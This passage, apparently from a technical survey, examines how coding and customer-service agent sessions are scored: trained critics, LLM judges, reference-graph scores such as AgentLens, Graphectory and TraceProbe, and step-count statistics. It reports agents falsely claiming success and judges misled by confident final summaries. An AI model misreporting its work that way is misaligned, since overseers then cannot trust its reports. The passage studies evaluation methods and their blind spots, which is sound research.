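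### SWE-RM, a scorer trained on test results

Instead of asking a general model for its opinion, a team can train a critic on runs with known results. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, did this with a model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active at a time. Tests labelled the training runs as successes or failures. The critic reads a whole trajectory and answers YES or NO without running any code, and its score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

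score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Shum and colleagues evaluated the critic on 32 runs of each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its AUC was 0.78 for runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.77 for runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. These figures pool easy and hard tasks, but the critic also helped choose among attempts at the same task. Picking the run that the critic scored highest out of the 32 raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max.

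The scores were also fairly well calibrated. For both agents, the average gap between the score and the actual success rate was about 5 percentage points. This calibration required a lot of labelled data; a version trained on only 500 examples had a gap of 48 points. The critic could score only 12.5% of the runs with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% with a limit of 128,000.

A model that is good at picking the best run may not work well as a training reward. Two early versions of SWE-RM were almost equally good at picking the best run (gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUCs differed by 0.095. When Shum and colleagues used them as rewards to train a coding agent, one produced steady improvement and the other made the training collapse. The finished SWE-RM worked best alongside tests. An agent trained with both solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained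 with tests alone. An agent trained with only SWE-RM's score improved quickly at first but did less well later in training.

### Confident summaries, length, family and repetition

Agents often claim success when they have failed, and a language model judging the session may accept the claim as true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs and tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could separate false claims of success from true ones. No combination of model and instructions exceeded an AUC of 0.65. Deleting the agent's final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUC from 0.58 to 0.64, which suggests that the message was misleading the model. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUC of about 0.83. If reviewers could read only 10% of the runs, using the classifier to choose them would catch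 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same kind of work, and its AUC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

It is less clear that coding judges make this mistake when they can see the code. Li randomly added the agent's final message to some of the patches, using 21 agent configurations and 100 tasks. The share of failing patches that judges accepted changed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The risk is probably greatest when the judge sees little besides the summary.

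Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct customer-support runs. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply couldn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones when the reply was the same. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply. A judge needs to see the agent's actions and be told to compare the agent's claims with them.

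Advani also gave judges bare lists of program calls from agents working with apps for email, shopping and payments. The judges tended to treat longer lists as signs of completed work, even when the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes testing for this directly by appending redundant repeats of steps to a correct run and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. A team could do the same with its own judge and a few dozen old sessions.

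The evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to text from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that part of any such gap may reflect real quality, so a fair test has to control for quality. Li did this by comparing only failed runs by web-browsing agents on the same tasks. One Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. With 14 such comparisons, a few differences of this size could be chance. Using a judge from another family is a simple precaution, but it doesn't address the much larger problem of judges accepting wrong patches.

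Repeated ratings of the same work also vary. When Li resubmitted the same patches, the judges gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found that scores for concrete matters, such as efficiency and tool choice, varied less between runs than scores for plan quality. Taking a majority vote over several ratings helps, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, and Peng and colleagues found that each extra vote helped less.

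Replacing the judge can shift all the scores. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had a Qwen and a Gemini model rate the same 2,070 trajectories. The two models' average scores for each agent configuration correlated at 0.95 or higher on every measure, but the choice of judge affected the scores more than the ranking. A target such as "an average above 4" therefore means little unless the judge stays the same.

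### A judge that graded revenue

The gptme agent Bob also used an LLM judge, which had different faults from its commit-based grader. The judge read the journal of each session and gave the session a grade between 0 and 1. According to timetobuildbob's *We Found Our LLM Judge Was Grading Based on Goals, Not Quality*, a post on Bob's blog, 88% of Claude Code sessions reached the passing grade of 0.55, but only 48% of gptme sessions did.

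The investigation found no missing data that could explain the gap. In 13 of 15 low-graded gptme sessions, the judge's written reasons included that the work didn't advance the project's top goals, which were about earning revenue. The judge marked down one session even though it described the work as useful maintenance. None of the written reasons for the low-graded gptme sessions cited poor work. Because Bob's grades influence later choices, these low grades steered work away from gptme.

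The post probably overstates how much this explains the gap. The same complaint appeared in 8 of 15 high-graded Claude Code sessions, so it didn't always prevent a good grade, and a difference as large as 13 against 8 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Scores also differed by model, averaging 0.66 for sessions with Claude Opus and about 0.49 for those with Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek. The post reports no independent comparison of the two groups' code, so we don't know how much the quality of their work differed. The planned fix is still sensible, because it compares sessions only with others of the same kind and separates progress towards goals from the quality of the work.

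Li found a similar mismatch in a case where the outcomes were known. In retail customer service, GPT-4o's rate of correctly completed requests was 9 percentage points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The judge had to assess whether the agent had followed company policy, which barred agents from using a tool and answering the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. The outcome check covered only the final database, where breaking the rule made no difference.

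## Scores that compare a session with known successful runs

Most of the scores described so far rate a session without comparing it to other attempts at the same task. Benchmarks make that comparison possible, because many agents attempt every task and hidden tests show which runs succeeded. A program can then score a new run by how closely it resembles the successful ones. Such a score no longer penalizes a long search that every successful agent also needed. But a run can take the same steps as the successful ones and still end in wrong code.

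### How AgentLens builds a reference

The most detailed score of this kind comes from *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the work of the same name by Podivilov and colleagues discussed earlier. The program first assigns every action in a run to one of four stages: exploration (searching and reading), implementation (changing source files), verification (running tests and checking edits), and orchestration (planning and bookkeeping).

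The stage depends partly on what the agent has already done. Opening a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. A search with grep is always exploration. The program assigns stages using fixed rules and no language model. Its labels matched the consensus of five engineers and two language models on 93.8% of 192 actions.

The program then merges several passing runs on the same task into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor. Suppose three agents solve the invoicing bug. All three search for the report function and open its file, then two edit the date comparison and the third edits the query that loads the invoices. The graph has a shared beginning and two branches, and every route from start to finish is a known way to pass. The program merges five passing runs per task and always leaves out the run it is scoring.

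When merging runs, the program treats two edits as the same action if they fall within the same function or class, or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. The edits don't have to contain the same code, so one that fixes a line can match one that leaves it broken.

### The formula and a worked score

AgentLens combines four signals, each shown here on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

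Alignment compares the run with the most similar route through the graph. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the route that the run follows in order and the share of the run's actions that match the route. Coverage is the share of all actions in the graph that the run matches, in any order.

Coherence measures whether the agent moves forward through the stages, for example from exploration to implementation, or falls back to earlier ones. It also penalizes blind retries, in which the agent repeats an action without learning anything new:

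coherence = 100 × forward / (forward + backward) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

A run with twelve transitions, made up of six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries, scores 100 × 6/8 × 8/12 = 50. The timing score splits the run into thirds and compares the mix of stages in each third with the reference. It is 100 when the mixes are identical.

Session A, the quick wrong fix from the earlier example, shows what this score can miss. For this comparison, we assume the reference has only one route and add two small steps to Session A so that both have six actions.

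| Third | Reference | Session A |
|---|---|---|
| First | search for the report function, open the report file | the same |
| Second | open the test file, edit the date comparison | open a settings file, edit the date comparison |
| Last | run the tests, reread the edited file | the same |

Five of the six actions match in order, so alignment and coverage are both 83.3. Session A moves forward twice and never back, and it has the same mix of stages in every third, so coherence and timing are both 100. The score is 16.7 + 12.5 + 30 + 35 = 94.2. The reference agents changed the comparison to "before the 1st of the next month", while Session A changed it to "on or before the 31st". The correct and wrong code differ only in the text of that edit, which the score doesn't compare.

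Coverage can also be low for a short, successful run when the graph is large. For one task in the plotting library Matplotlib, the merged graph has 359 actions, although one known solution takes nine. Each action in a run can match only one action in the graph, so a perfect nine-step run would cover at most 2.5% of it. A longer run can cover more of the graph just by taking more actions.

### How well the score separates passes from failures

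Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They required at least five passing runs per task and ended up with 47 tasks and 1,815 runs (1,136 passed and 679 failed). This rule can't fully explain the smaller sample, because the 13 excluded tasks can have at most four passing runs each, or 52 in total, but 253 passing runs are missing. The researchers chose the formula's weights on a separate set of 278 runs, then kept them fixed.

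The combined score had an AUC of 0.766. This figure pools easy and hard tasks, so some of the separation may come from task difficulty.

A simpler method was better than the merged graph at predicting whether the code passes, with an AUC of 0.805. It compares a run with each known passing run separately and keeps the best match. The merged graph is still useful to someone reading a run, because it can show the step at which the run left all the known routes.

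Sahoo and colleagues report that the combined score separates passing and failing runs significantly, with a p-value of 0.0017, but that none of its four signals does so alone. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. Their finding can't be right for the full data. With 1,815 runs and an AUC of 0.728 for coherence alone, the standard version of their test would give a p-value far below one in a billion, but they report 0.603. A value that high fits a sample of a few dozen runs, and they don't give the size of the sample they tested. The AUCs are more informative, and range from 0.653 to 0.728 for single signals, so each signal probably carries some information and combining them helps a little.

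A test on a single task suggests that a score can also depend heavily on which successful runs are available as references. Sahoo and colleagues built references from ten different sets of four passing runs. The average AUC was 0.667 with one set and 1.000 with six others.

### The passes that AgentLens calls lucky

The best-known result from AgentLens is that 10.7% of the passing runs were "lucky passes", meaning that they reached a passing patch through a poor process. This figure comes from a second score with a different formula:

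quality = 0.25 × route coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages present + 0.12 × stage order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Route coverage is the share of the best-matching route that the run covers. Another new component is the share of the reference's stages that appear in the run, and stage order measures how similar the two sequences of stages are. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which adds 10 points to the score of every pass. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run ideal if it scores at least 70 (229 runs), solid if it scores from 47 up to 70 (785 runs), and lucky if it scores below 47 (122 runs).

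Sahoo and colleagues derived the cut-off of 47 from the first score. On the separate set of 278 runs, a first score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. They rounded this up and applied it to the quality score, which omits timing, the most heavily weighted signal in the first score, and adds 10 points for passing. A 47 on one scale needn't mean the same as a 47 on the other, so 10.7% isn't a firm estimate of how common poor processes are. The figure also depends on which runs serve as the reference, and it fell to 8.3% when they rebuilt the graphs from randomly chosen runs by other models.

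The results by model raise a more serious doubt about what the quality score measures. The average scores in this table leave out the 10 points for passing, so that passing and failing runs are on the same scale.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score, passing runs | Average score, failing runs | Passes called lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 56.2 | 55.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 57.4 | 57.7 | 1.0% |
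| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 46.7 | 42.4 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 46.1 | 37.4 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 44.7 | 34.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 48.3 | 37.7 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 49.2 | 39.3 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 53.4 | 47.1 | 4.1% |

For the two models with the highest pass rates, passing and failing runs have nearly the same average score. Each of these models has only about 30 failing runs, so the averages are uncertain, but there is no sign of a large gap. Failing runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 average 13 points more than passing runs by GPT-4.1. A team that used this score to compare sessions from different models would learn much more about each model's habits than about which code was correct.

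The overlap is also large across the whole data set. Without the 10 points, every lucky pass has a process score below 37, while 54.9% of the failing runs score at least 40. A team that accepted only runs scoring 37 or above would reject 10.7% of the passes and accept at least 54.9% of the failures.

### What the lucky passes have in common

Sahoo and colleagues describe lucky passes as showing repeated loops, blind retries, missing verification or stages out of order. But loops and retries were both more common in ideal passes. Regression loops occurred in 18.0% of lucky passes and 47.6% of ideal ones, and blind retries in 39.3% and 44.5%. Where blind retries occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky passes and 2.7 in ideal ones.

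Almost all of the 122 lucky passes left the reference routes early, and 94.3% carried a label for missing verification. But 65 of them contained at least one verification action, so the label doesn't mean that the agent checked nothing. A program sorted the passes into five types, and no one reviewed the patches.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Average actions | Runs with any verification |
|---|---|---|---|
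| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 60% |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 56% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 80% |
| Different but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 87% |

These types have little in common apart from a low score. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal passes, which are very short runs that stop without a test. GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one of them, it made a one-line fix to the web framework Django and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, then kept reading the same directories for another 57 steps. The run was seriously inefficient, using 2.6 million tokens, but that is no reason to doubt the fix.

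The program itself classified 15 of the lucky passes (12.3%) as valid solutions that differed from the reference. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, confirmed it, fixed it and tested the fix. This is close to the process most programmers would recommend, but the run scored only 37 because few of its actions matched the reference. Leaving out all 15 lowers the overall share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

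The 41 passes labelled incomplete may include more such cases. The program labels a fix incomplete by comparing it with the reference, and these runs covered only 16.7% of the reference on average. Some may be partial fixes that passed because the tests were weak, as Sahoo and colleagues believe. Others may be complete fixes that took a different approach, and low coverage can't distinguish the two.

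A bug in the Python library Requests accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, more than any other task. According to Sahoo and colleagues, two of them made no change to the library's source code. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in the other, GPT-4.1 read and searched for 34 steps without an edit. Either the tests passed without a fix, which is a fault in the benchmark or its setup, or the log analysis missed the edits and the low scores are unreliable.

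For now, a "lucky" run is best understood as one that differs from the known successful runs and usually includes less checking. Sahoo and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether lucky patches are more likely to be wrong than the others, as the name suggests. Such a test would run additional hidden tests on lucky and ideal patches, or ask maintainers to review both without knowing which was which. Sahoo and colleagues warn that a run with a high score can contain an incorrect or insecure patch, and they advise against using the score to approve code automatically.

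### Graphectory measures each run by itself

Some of these problems come from the reference. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Graphectory, which draws a separate graph for every run without using a reference. Each distinct action is a point. One kind of line connects actions in the order the agent took them, and another connects directories to the files and blocks of code inside them. If the agent repeats an action, the line returns to the same point and forms a loop.

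Graphectory computes six measures from this graph, including the number of distinct actions, the number of loops and how widely the agent searched. Liu and colleagues applied them to 4,000 runs, in which two agents (SWE-agent and OpenHands) attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with each of four models. Failed runs generally had larger graphs and more loops. With DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral Small, most measures differed significantly between solved and unsolved tasks.

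With Claude Sonnet 4, they generally did not. Liu and colleagues explain that the model explores widely and tests its patches several times even when it succeeds, so its successful runs also have large graphs. This fits the AgentLens results, in which the three Claude models had the smallest gaps between passing and failing runs. The two studies used different measures and different Claude models, so the pattern is less likely to come from one flawed formula. A score that works with weaker models may stop working when a team switches to a stronger one.

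Liu and colleagues also defined patterns that suggest inefficiency, such as viewing the same file repeatedly or moving back up through the directories. They found more of these in the runs of the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, than in those of less successful models. But when they read a sample of the runs to validate the patterns, none of those the program had flagged turned out to be wasteful. This is further evidence against subtracting points for repeated tests.

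Graphectory can also compare a run with the plan in the agent's instructions, which is to find the faulty code, edit it and then test the change. This plan is available for every task, unlike a set of successful runs. But a run can depart from the plan and still succeed. On one Django bug, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 found the right file, edited it once and submitted a correct patch without running a test.

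These signals may be more useful during a run than afterwards. Liu and colleagues had a program warn SWE-agent when it got stuck in a loop, skipped a stage or stayed in one stage too long. They tested this with the three models other than Claude, on 86 cases in which an agent had repeatedly shown such problems. The number of solved cases rose from about 9 to about 19, and the runs became much shorter. Part of the increase may come from the way they counted, because a case without warnings counted as solved only if all of its repeated problem runs succeeded, which is harder than succeeding once. Even a real improvement would show that interrupting loops helps, not that a finished run with few loops contains correct code.

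### TraceProbe compares a run with one success

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses TraceProbe, a program that compares a run with a single successful run on the same task. TraceProbe converts both logs into nine types of action and finds the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order. It then examines the remaining actions and rates the agreement between the runs as strong, moderate or weak in three areas: which files the agent chose, how stable its edits were, and how it finished.

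They used newer systems than the other two studies. Their 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified cover Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with each of those two models and with GLM-5.

Successful runs vary so much that a difference from one of them can mean very little. When Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs by GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, Codex and OpenCode, 95.0% of the failed runs differed noticeably in their choice of files. But in a wider comparison of the same two systems that didn't select for failure, the figure was 93.0%. A different choice of files is therefore almost no evidence of failure for this pair.

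For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the same figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, so the difference was more informative. Each wider comparison includes some failed runs, which makes the contrast look slightly smaller than it is. A team would still have to check how much two successful runs normally differ in its own systems before treating a difference as a warning.

Some ratings depend more than others on which successful run is used as the reference. When Shu and colleagues replaced the original reference with the shortest successful run available for each task, the rating for choice of files changed in 0.69% of comparisons, while the rating for stable edits changed in 22.1%.

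TraceProbe also searches single runs for fixed patterns. The clearest sign of failure was a long series of searches and reads without an edit or a test, which appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. This pattern was also much more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. A test was missing at the end of 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones. This fits poorly with the idea that an untested pass is a lucky one, but it may partly reflect how TraceProbe reads logs, because it recorded a passing test command in fewer than 5% of runs for each of the five systems.

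Shu and colleagues present TraceProbe as a way to find runs worth inspecting and to compare how systems behave. They say it can't replace test results or establish why a particular run failed. They found that a failed run typically first departed from a successful one, at the level of functions, about 20 steps before the failed run ended. That point is a useful place to start reading when trying to understand a failure. Their evidence supports this use much better than it would support a grade for each session.

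### Why ordinary sessions have no reference

As tested, AgentLens needs five verified successes on a task before it can score another run. TraceProbe needs only one, but even one is rarely available in ordinary work, where a user asks for a change once, one agent attempts it, and no hidden tests confirm the result. A team with five verified solutions could merge one and would have little reason to score another run.

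References from similar past tasks are hard to use as a substitute because the programs match actions by the files and functions they involve. The actions that fixed an invoicing report won't match the ones needed to fix a login page, even if both agents worked in the same careful way. Shu and colleagues suggest that when no official fix exists, a program could infer which files are relevant from the changes that survive to the end of a run and from references in tests and imports. But if the agent edited the wrong file and left the change in place, a program using surviving changes would mark that file as relevant.

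A company can meet the requirement by keeping a fixed set of old tasks and running each new agent version on them many times. A reference graph could then show that the new version explores more or tests less than the old one. But those tasks would come with tests, which already measure correct code more directly. The graph would mainly add information about cost and working habits.

The coherence part of AgentLens could work on ordinary logs, because its formula uses only the run's own stages and retries. Coherence alone had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.766 for the full score, so the three signals that need a reference added about 0.04 on this benchmark. But Sahoo and colleagues tested coherence only on OpenHands runs of benchmark tasks, where one request leads to one patch and no user interrupts. In a real session, a user may ask for a second change after the first one passes its tests.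 The agent then goes from verification back to exploration, which the formula counts as a step backwards.

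## Comparisons of successful and failed runs

A program can score any log by its length, because counting an agent's steps doesn't require a reference solution. On the same task, successful runs are slightly longer than failed ones. Across all tasks, failed runs are longer on average, but hard tasks take more steps and agents fail them more often, so this average doesn't justify giving shorter runs a higher score. Habits such as reading before editing have a clearer link with success, but the evidence comes from comparing whole agents, and the link may not hold between two sessions with the same agent.

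### Failed runs take more steps

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of successful and failed runs by three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, counting every thought, action and result as a separate step. The gap was smallest for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, where failed runs were 12.6% longer on average (178 steps against 158). It was largest for an October 2024 version of OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, where failed runs were 82.5% longer (99 steps against 54). The paper suggests that monitoring runs or stopping them early could save computation on attempts that are bound to fail.

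The lengths of successful and failed runs overlap heavily, even in these data. The longest successful OpenHands run on SWE-bench Verified took 295 steps, and the longest failed one took 297. A score that starts at 100 and subtracts a point for every step would therefore not reliably separate the two groups. Formulas like agtrace's already tend to penalize long sessions.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* repeats the comparison with 19 agents built from eight scaffolds and 14 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. With a few runs missing, this gave 9,374 trajectories. Every agent took more steps when it failed, from 14.0% more for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% more for SWE-agent with a small open model.

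The paper also gives a figure called Cliff's δ for each agent, which is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. This converts directly into the AUC of a score that ranks shorter runs higher:

AUC = (1 + δ) / 2

The values of δ range from 0.173 to 0.567 depending on the agent, so the AUC of this score would be between 0.59 and 0.78. AgentLens's combined score, which uses known solutions, reached about 0.78 on other runs.

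### On the same task, successful runs are longer

An agent's failed runs are mostly runs on harder tasks, and all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that few agents could solve. To remove this difference, *Beyond Resolution Rates* also compares runs on the same task. The comparison leaves out 29 tasks that every agent solved and 55 that none did, including twelve that needed only a simple fix. On the remaining 416, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, or 63%. (The paper puts the difference at 10%, which is how much shorter the failed runs were. The successful ones were 11% longer.)

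An invented example with two tasks shows how both results can be true at once.

| | Passing runs | Average steps | Failing runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90 | 22 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard task | 10 | 66 | 90 | 60 |
| Both tasks | 100 | 26.4 | 100 | 55.8 |

Passing runs are longer than failing runs on each task, but shorter when the tasks are combined. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because 90 of the 100 passes come from the easy task, where runs are shorter, and 90 of the 100 failures come from the hard task. Passing runs therefore average (90 × 22 + 10 × 66) / 100 = 26.4 steps, and failing runs average (10 × 18 + 90 × 60) / 100 = 55.8 steps.

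If every run had exactly the average length shown in its row, a score that ranks shorter runs higher would put the passing run first in 8,100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of a passing and a failing run, for an AUC of 0.81. All of those 8,100 pairs match a pass on the easy task with a failure on the hard one. When both runs are on the same task, the score would always put the failing run first. A team that used it to choose between a passing and a failing attempt at one task would therefore pick the faulty code every time. If the team used it to compare developers, those with the hardest work would get the lowest scores.

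Task difficulty has a very strong effect in real data too. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, on SWE-bench Verified. They scored each task by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. This score contains no information about the run, but it separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.92. Programs they trained to predict failure from a run's first 20 steps reached only 0.62 to 0.63. The AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of failed and successful runs, and 99.66% of these pairs were runs on different tasks. A high AUC across a whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a session score measures anything about the session.

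### Differences between agents

The same-task comparison is confounded by differences between agents. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the successful and failed runs on a task always come from different agents. If the agents that solve the most tasks also tend to take more steps, successful runs will be longer even if taking more steps never helps.

Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each attempt the same task ten times. The strong agent always takes 50 steps and succeeds eight times. The weak agent always takes 35 steps and succeeds four times. The twelve successful runs average (8 × 50 + 4 × 35) / 12 = 45 steps, and the eight failed runs average (2 × 50 + 6 × 35) / 8 = 38.75. This gap is similar to the one in the real data, even though each agent's successful and failed runs are the same length. So the reversal is a good reason to stop penalizing long sessions, but it doesn't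 justify rewarding them.

To measure how much the choice of model matters when the task stays the same, Shi and Assunção compared pairs of runs in which one model solved a task and another failed it. Guessing that the model with the worse overall record had failed was right in 72% of pairs. The programs that read the first 20 steps were right in only 60% to 61%. They were right in 68% to 69% of pairs when the weaker model had failed, but in only about 42% when the stronger model had. Although these programs did not have information about which model produced a run, they had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models by how they work, and they gave those models lower scores even when they succeeded.

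Individual examples can mislead in the same way. On a one-line bug in Django, SWE-agent took 37 steps with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36 with GPT-4. Claude 4 Sonnet made one edit and solved the task, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* uses this pair to make the fair point that the kind of steps matters more than their number. But a score that counted syntax errors might only distinguish Claude 4 Sonnet from GPT-4, and a team that uses a single agent needs to distinguish that agent's good sessions from its bad ones.

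Failed runs also differ between agents. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that, on tasks built from scientific software, a Qwen model's failed attempts lasted an average of 48.5 minutes and a Haiku model's lasted 7.7 minutes. Qwen used up its budget on 37.3% of its attempts, while Haiku had no recorded timeouts. A rule that flagged every session longer than 30 minutes would miss most of Haiku's failures.

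### Habits of successful agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* concludes that length is unreliable and examines what agents do with their steps. Three habits correlated with the number of tasks an agent solved. The correlations below range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means agents with more of the habit solved fewer tasks. Validation includes running tests and running scripts that reproduce the bug.

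| Habit | Correlation with the share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on patches | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the whole run on validation | +0.50 |

These correlations are strong, and they agree with the common advice to programmers to read code before changing it and to test the change. But each correlation is based on only 19 data points, one per agent, so the true value for validation could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 0.8. The older models edited early and solved few problems, so the correlations may also partly reflect several years of general improvement in language models.

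A correlation across agents can have the opposite sign within each agent. Suppose Agent A solves 30% of its tasks and spends 8% of its steps on validation when it succeeds and 12% when it fails. Agent B solves 70% and spends 33% when it succeeds and 37% when it fails. Agent B validates more and solves more tasks, but both agents validate more in the sessions that fail, perhaps because a difficult bug leads to many failed tests. A team that used the correlation across agents to grade Agent B's sessions would tend to grade the failed sessions higher.

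The paper nonetheless proposes a monitor that would flag single runs in which the agent starts patching too early, but its data give reason to doubt that this would work. For six of the agents, the study compared each habit with the size of the change a task required and found almost no relationship. Claude 3 Opus made its first edit immediately on both small and large tasks, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited nine or ten steps. If an agent always starts editing at about the same point, the timing can't distinguish its good sessions from its bad ones. The monitor would flag nearly every Claude 3 Opus run, including the 15% that solved the task. These timings are averages, and individual runs may vary more, but the study doesn't test whether that variation is related to success.

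The two best agents also had similar success rates despite very different amounts of validation. Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks and spent 39.3% of its steps on validation, the highest share of all 19 agents. The Trae scaffold with the model Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.5% and spent 0.1% on validation, the lowest share. The paper explains that a strong enough model can write correct patches without testing them. The fixed text patterns used to classify steps may also have missed some of Trae's tests. Either way, a score that rewarded validation would rate these two agents very differently.

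### Reproducing the bug before editing

Researchers chose the three habits measured in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, but *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from the logs. In grounded theory, a social science method, researchers label what happens in each case, group the labels into categories, and stop when new cases add little. Lu and colleagues used language models for this work. One model labels the events in each run, another groups the labels from a batch of runs, and a third merges the groups into a shared list. The process ends when two batches in a row add few new categories.

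In 2,000 runs by SWE-agent, successful runs tended to explore the project and reproduce the bug with a small script or test before editing the code. Failed runs more often relied on sweeping workarounds or on tests that did not reproduce the original problem. Session B in the earlier invoicing example resembled the successful runs in starting with a failing test, but it lost points for this under agtrace's formula.

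Lu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each behaviour relates to failure, adjusting for the others. Runs that built a small reproducer after looking around had about 84% lower odds of failure, while those that used a sweeping workaround had about 60 times higher odds. The directions are plausible, but the sizes are very uncertain because only 167 of the 2,000 runs succeeded and the model estimated the effects of dozens of behaviours from 396 runs. The label "sweeping workaround" is also partly a judgement that the fix is bad, so its association with failure is unsurprising.

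Lu and colleagues also used the categories to predict failure from the first half of each run, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77 depending on the language model. The same models scored 0.70 to 0.80 when asked to predict failure directly, so the categories were more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Task difficulty may have affected both results, because the researchers divided their data by run and not by task. Runs on the same task could appear in both the training and test data, and a program could do well by learning which tasks are hard.

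This study also found that, for agents that browse the web, clicking a visible button was associated with success, while clicking it and then declaring the task finished without checking the result was associated with failure. Evidence from coding agents gives weaker support for deducting points from a session that ends without a test. As mentioned earlier, Shu and colleagues found that successful runs lacked a final test slightly more often than failed ones.

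### Equal success with different ways of working

If good habits were necessary for success, agents with equal success should work in similar ways. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) tested this in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, using much more data and newer models. They collected 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to open-source projects. They used a program to classify each action by type, such as searching, reading, editing or testing, and then found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold with different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other.

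Badertdinov and Golubev compared each pair of agents on six measures: the number of actions, the share spent on exploration, the number of edits outside test files, the number of test runs, repeated failures, and actions after the last productive step. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three measures. To find out how often this happens by chance, they split each agent's runs into two random halves and compared them. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of cases.

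Two agents with the same solve rate may solve different tasks, which could explain some of the differences between them. Three case studies avoid this problem because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved the task in all five of its runs. The table shows averages per run.

| Project | Actions, Claude Opus 5 | Actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | Test runs, Claude Opus 5 | Test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
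| PyPSA | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| LSDB | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

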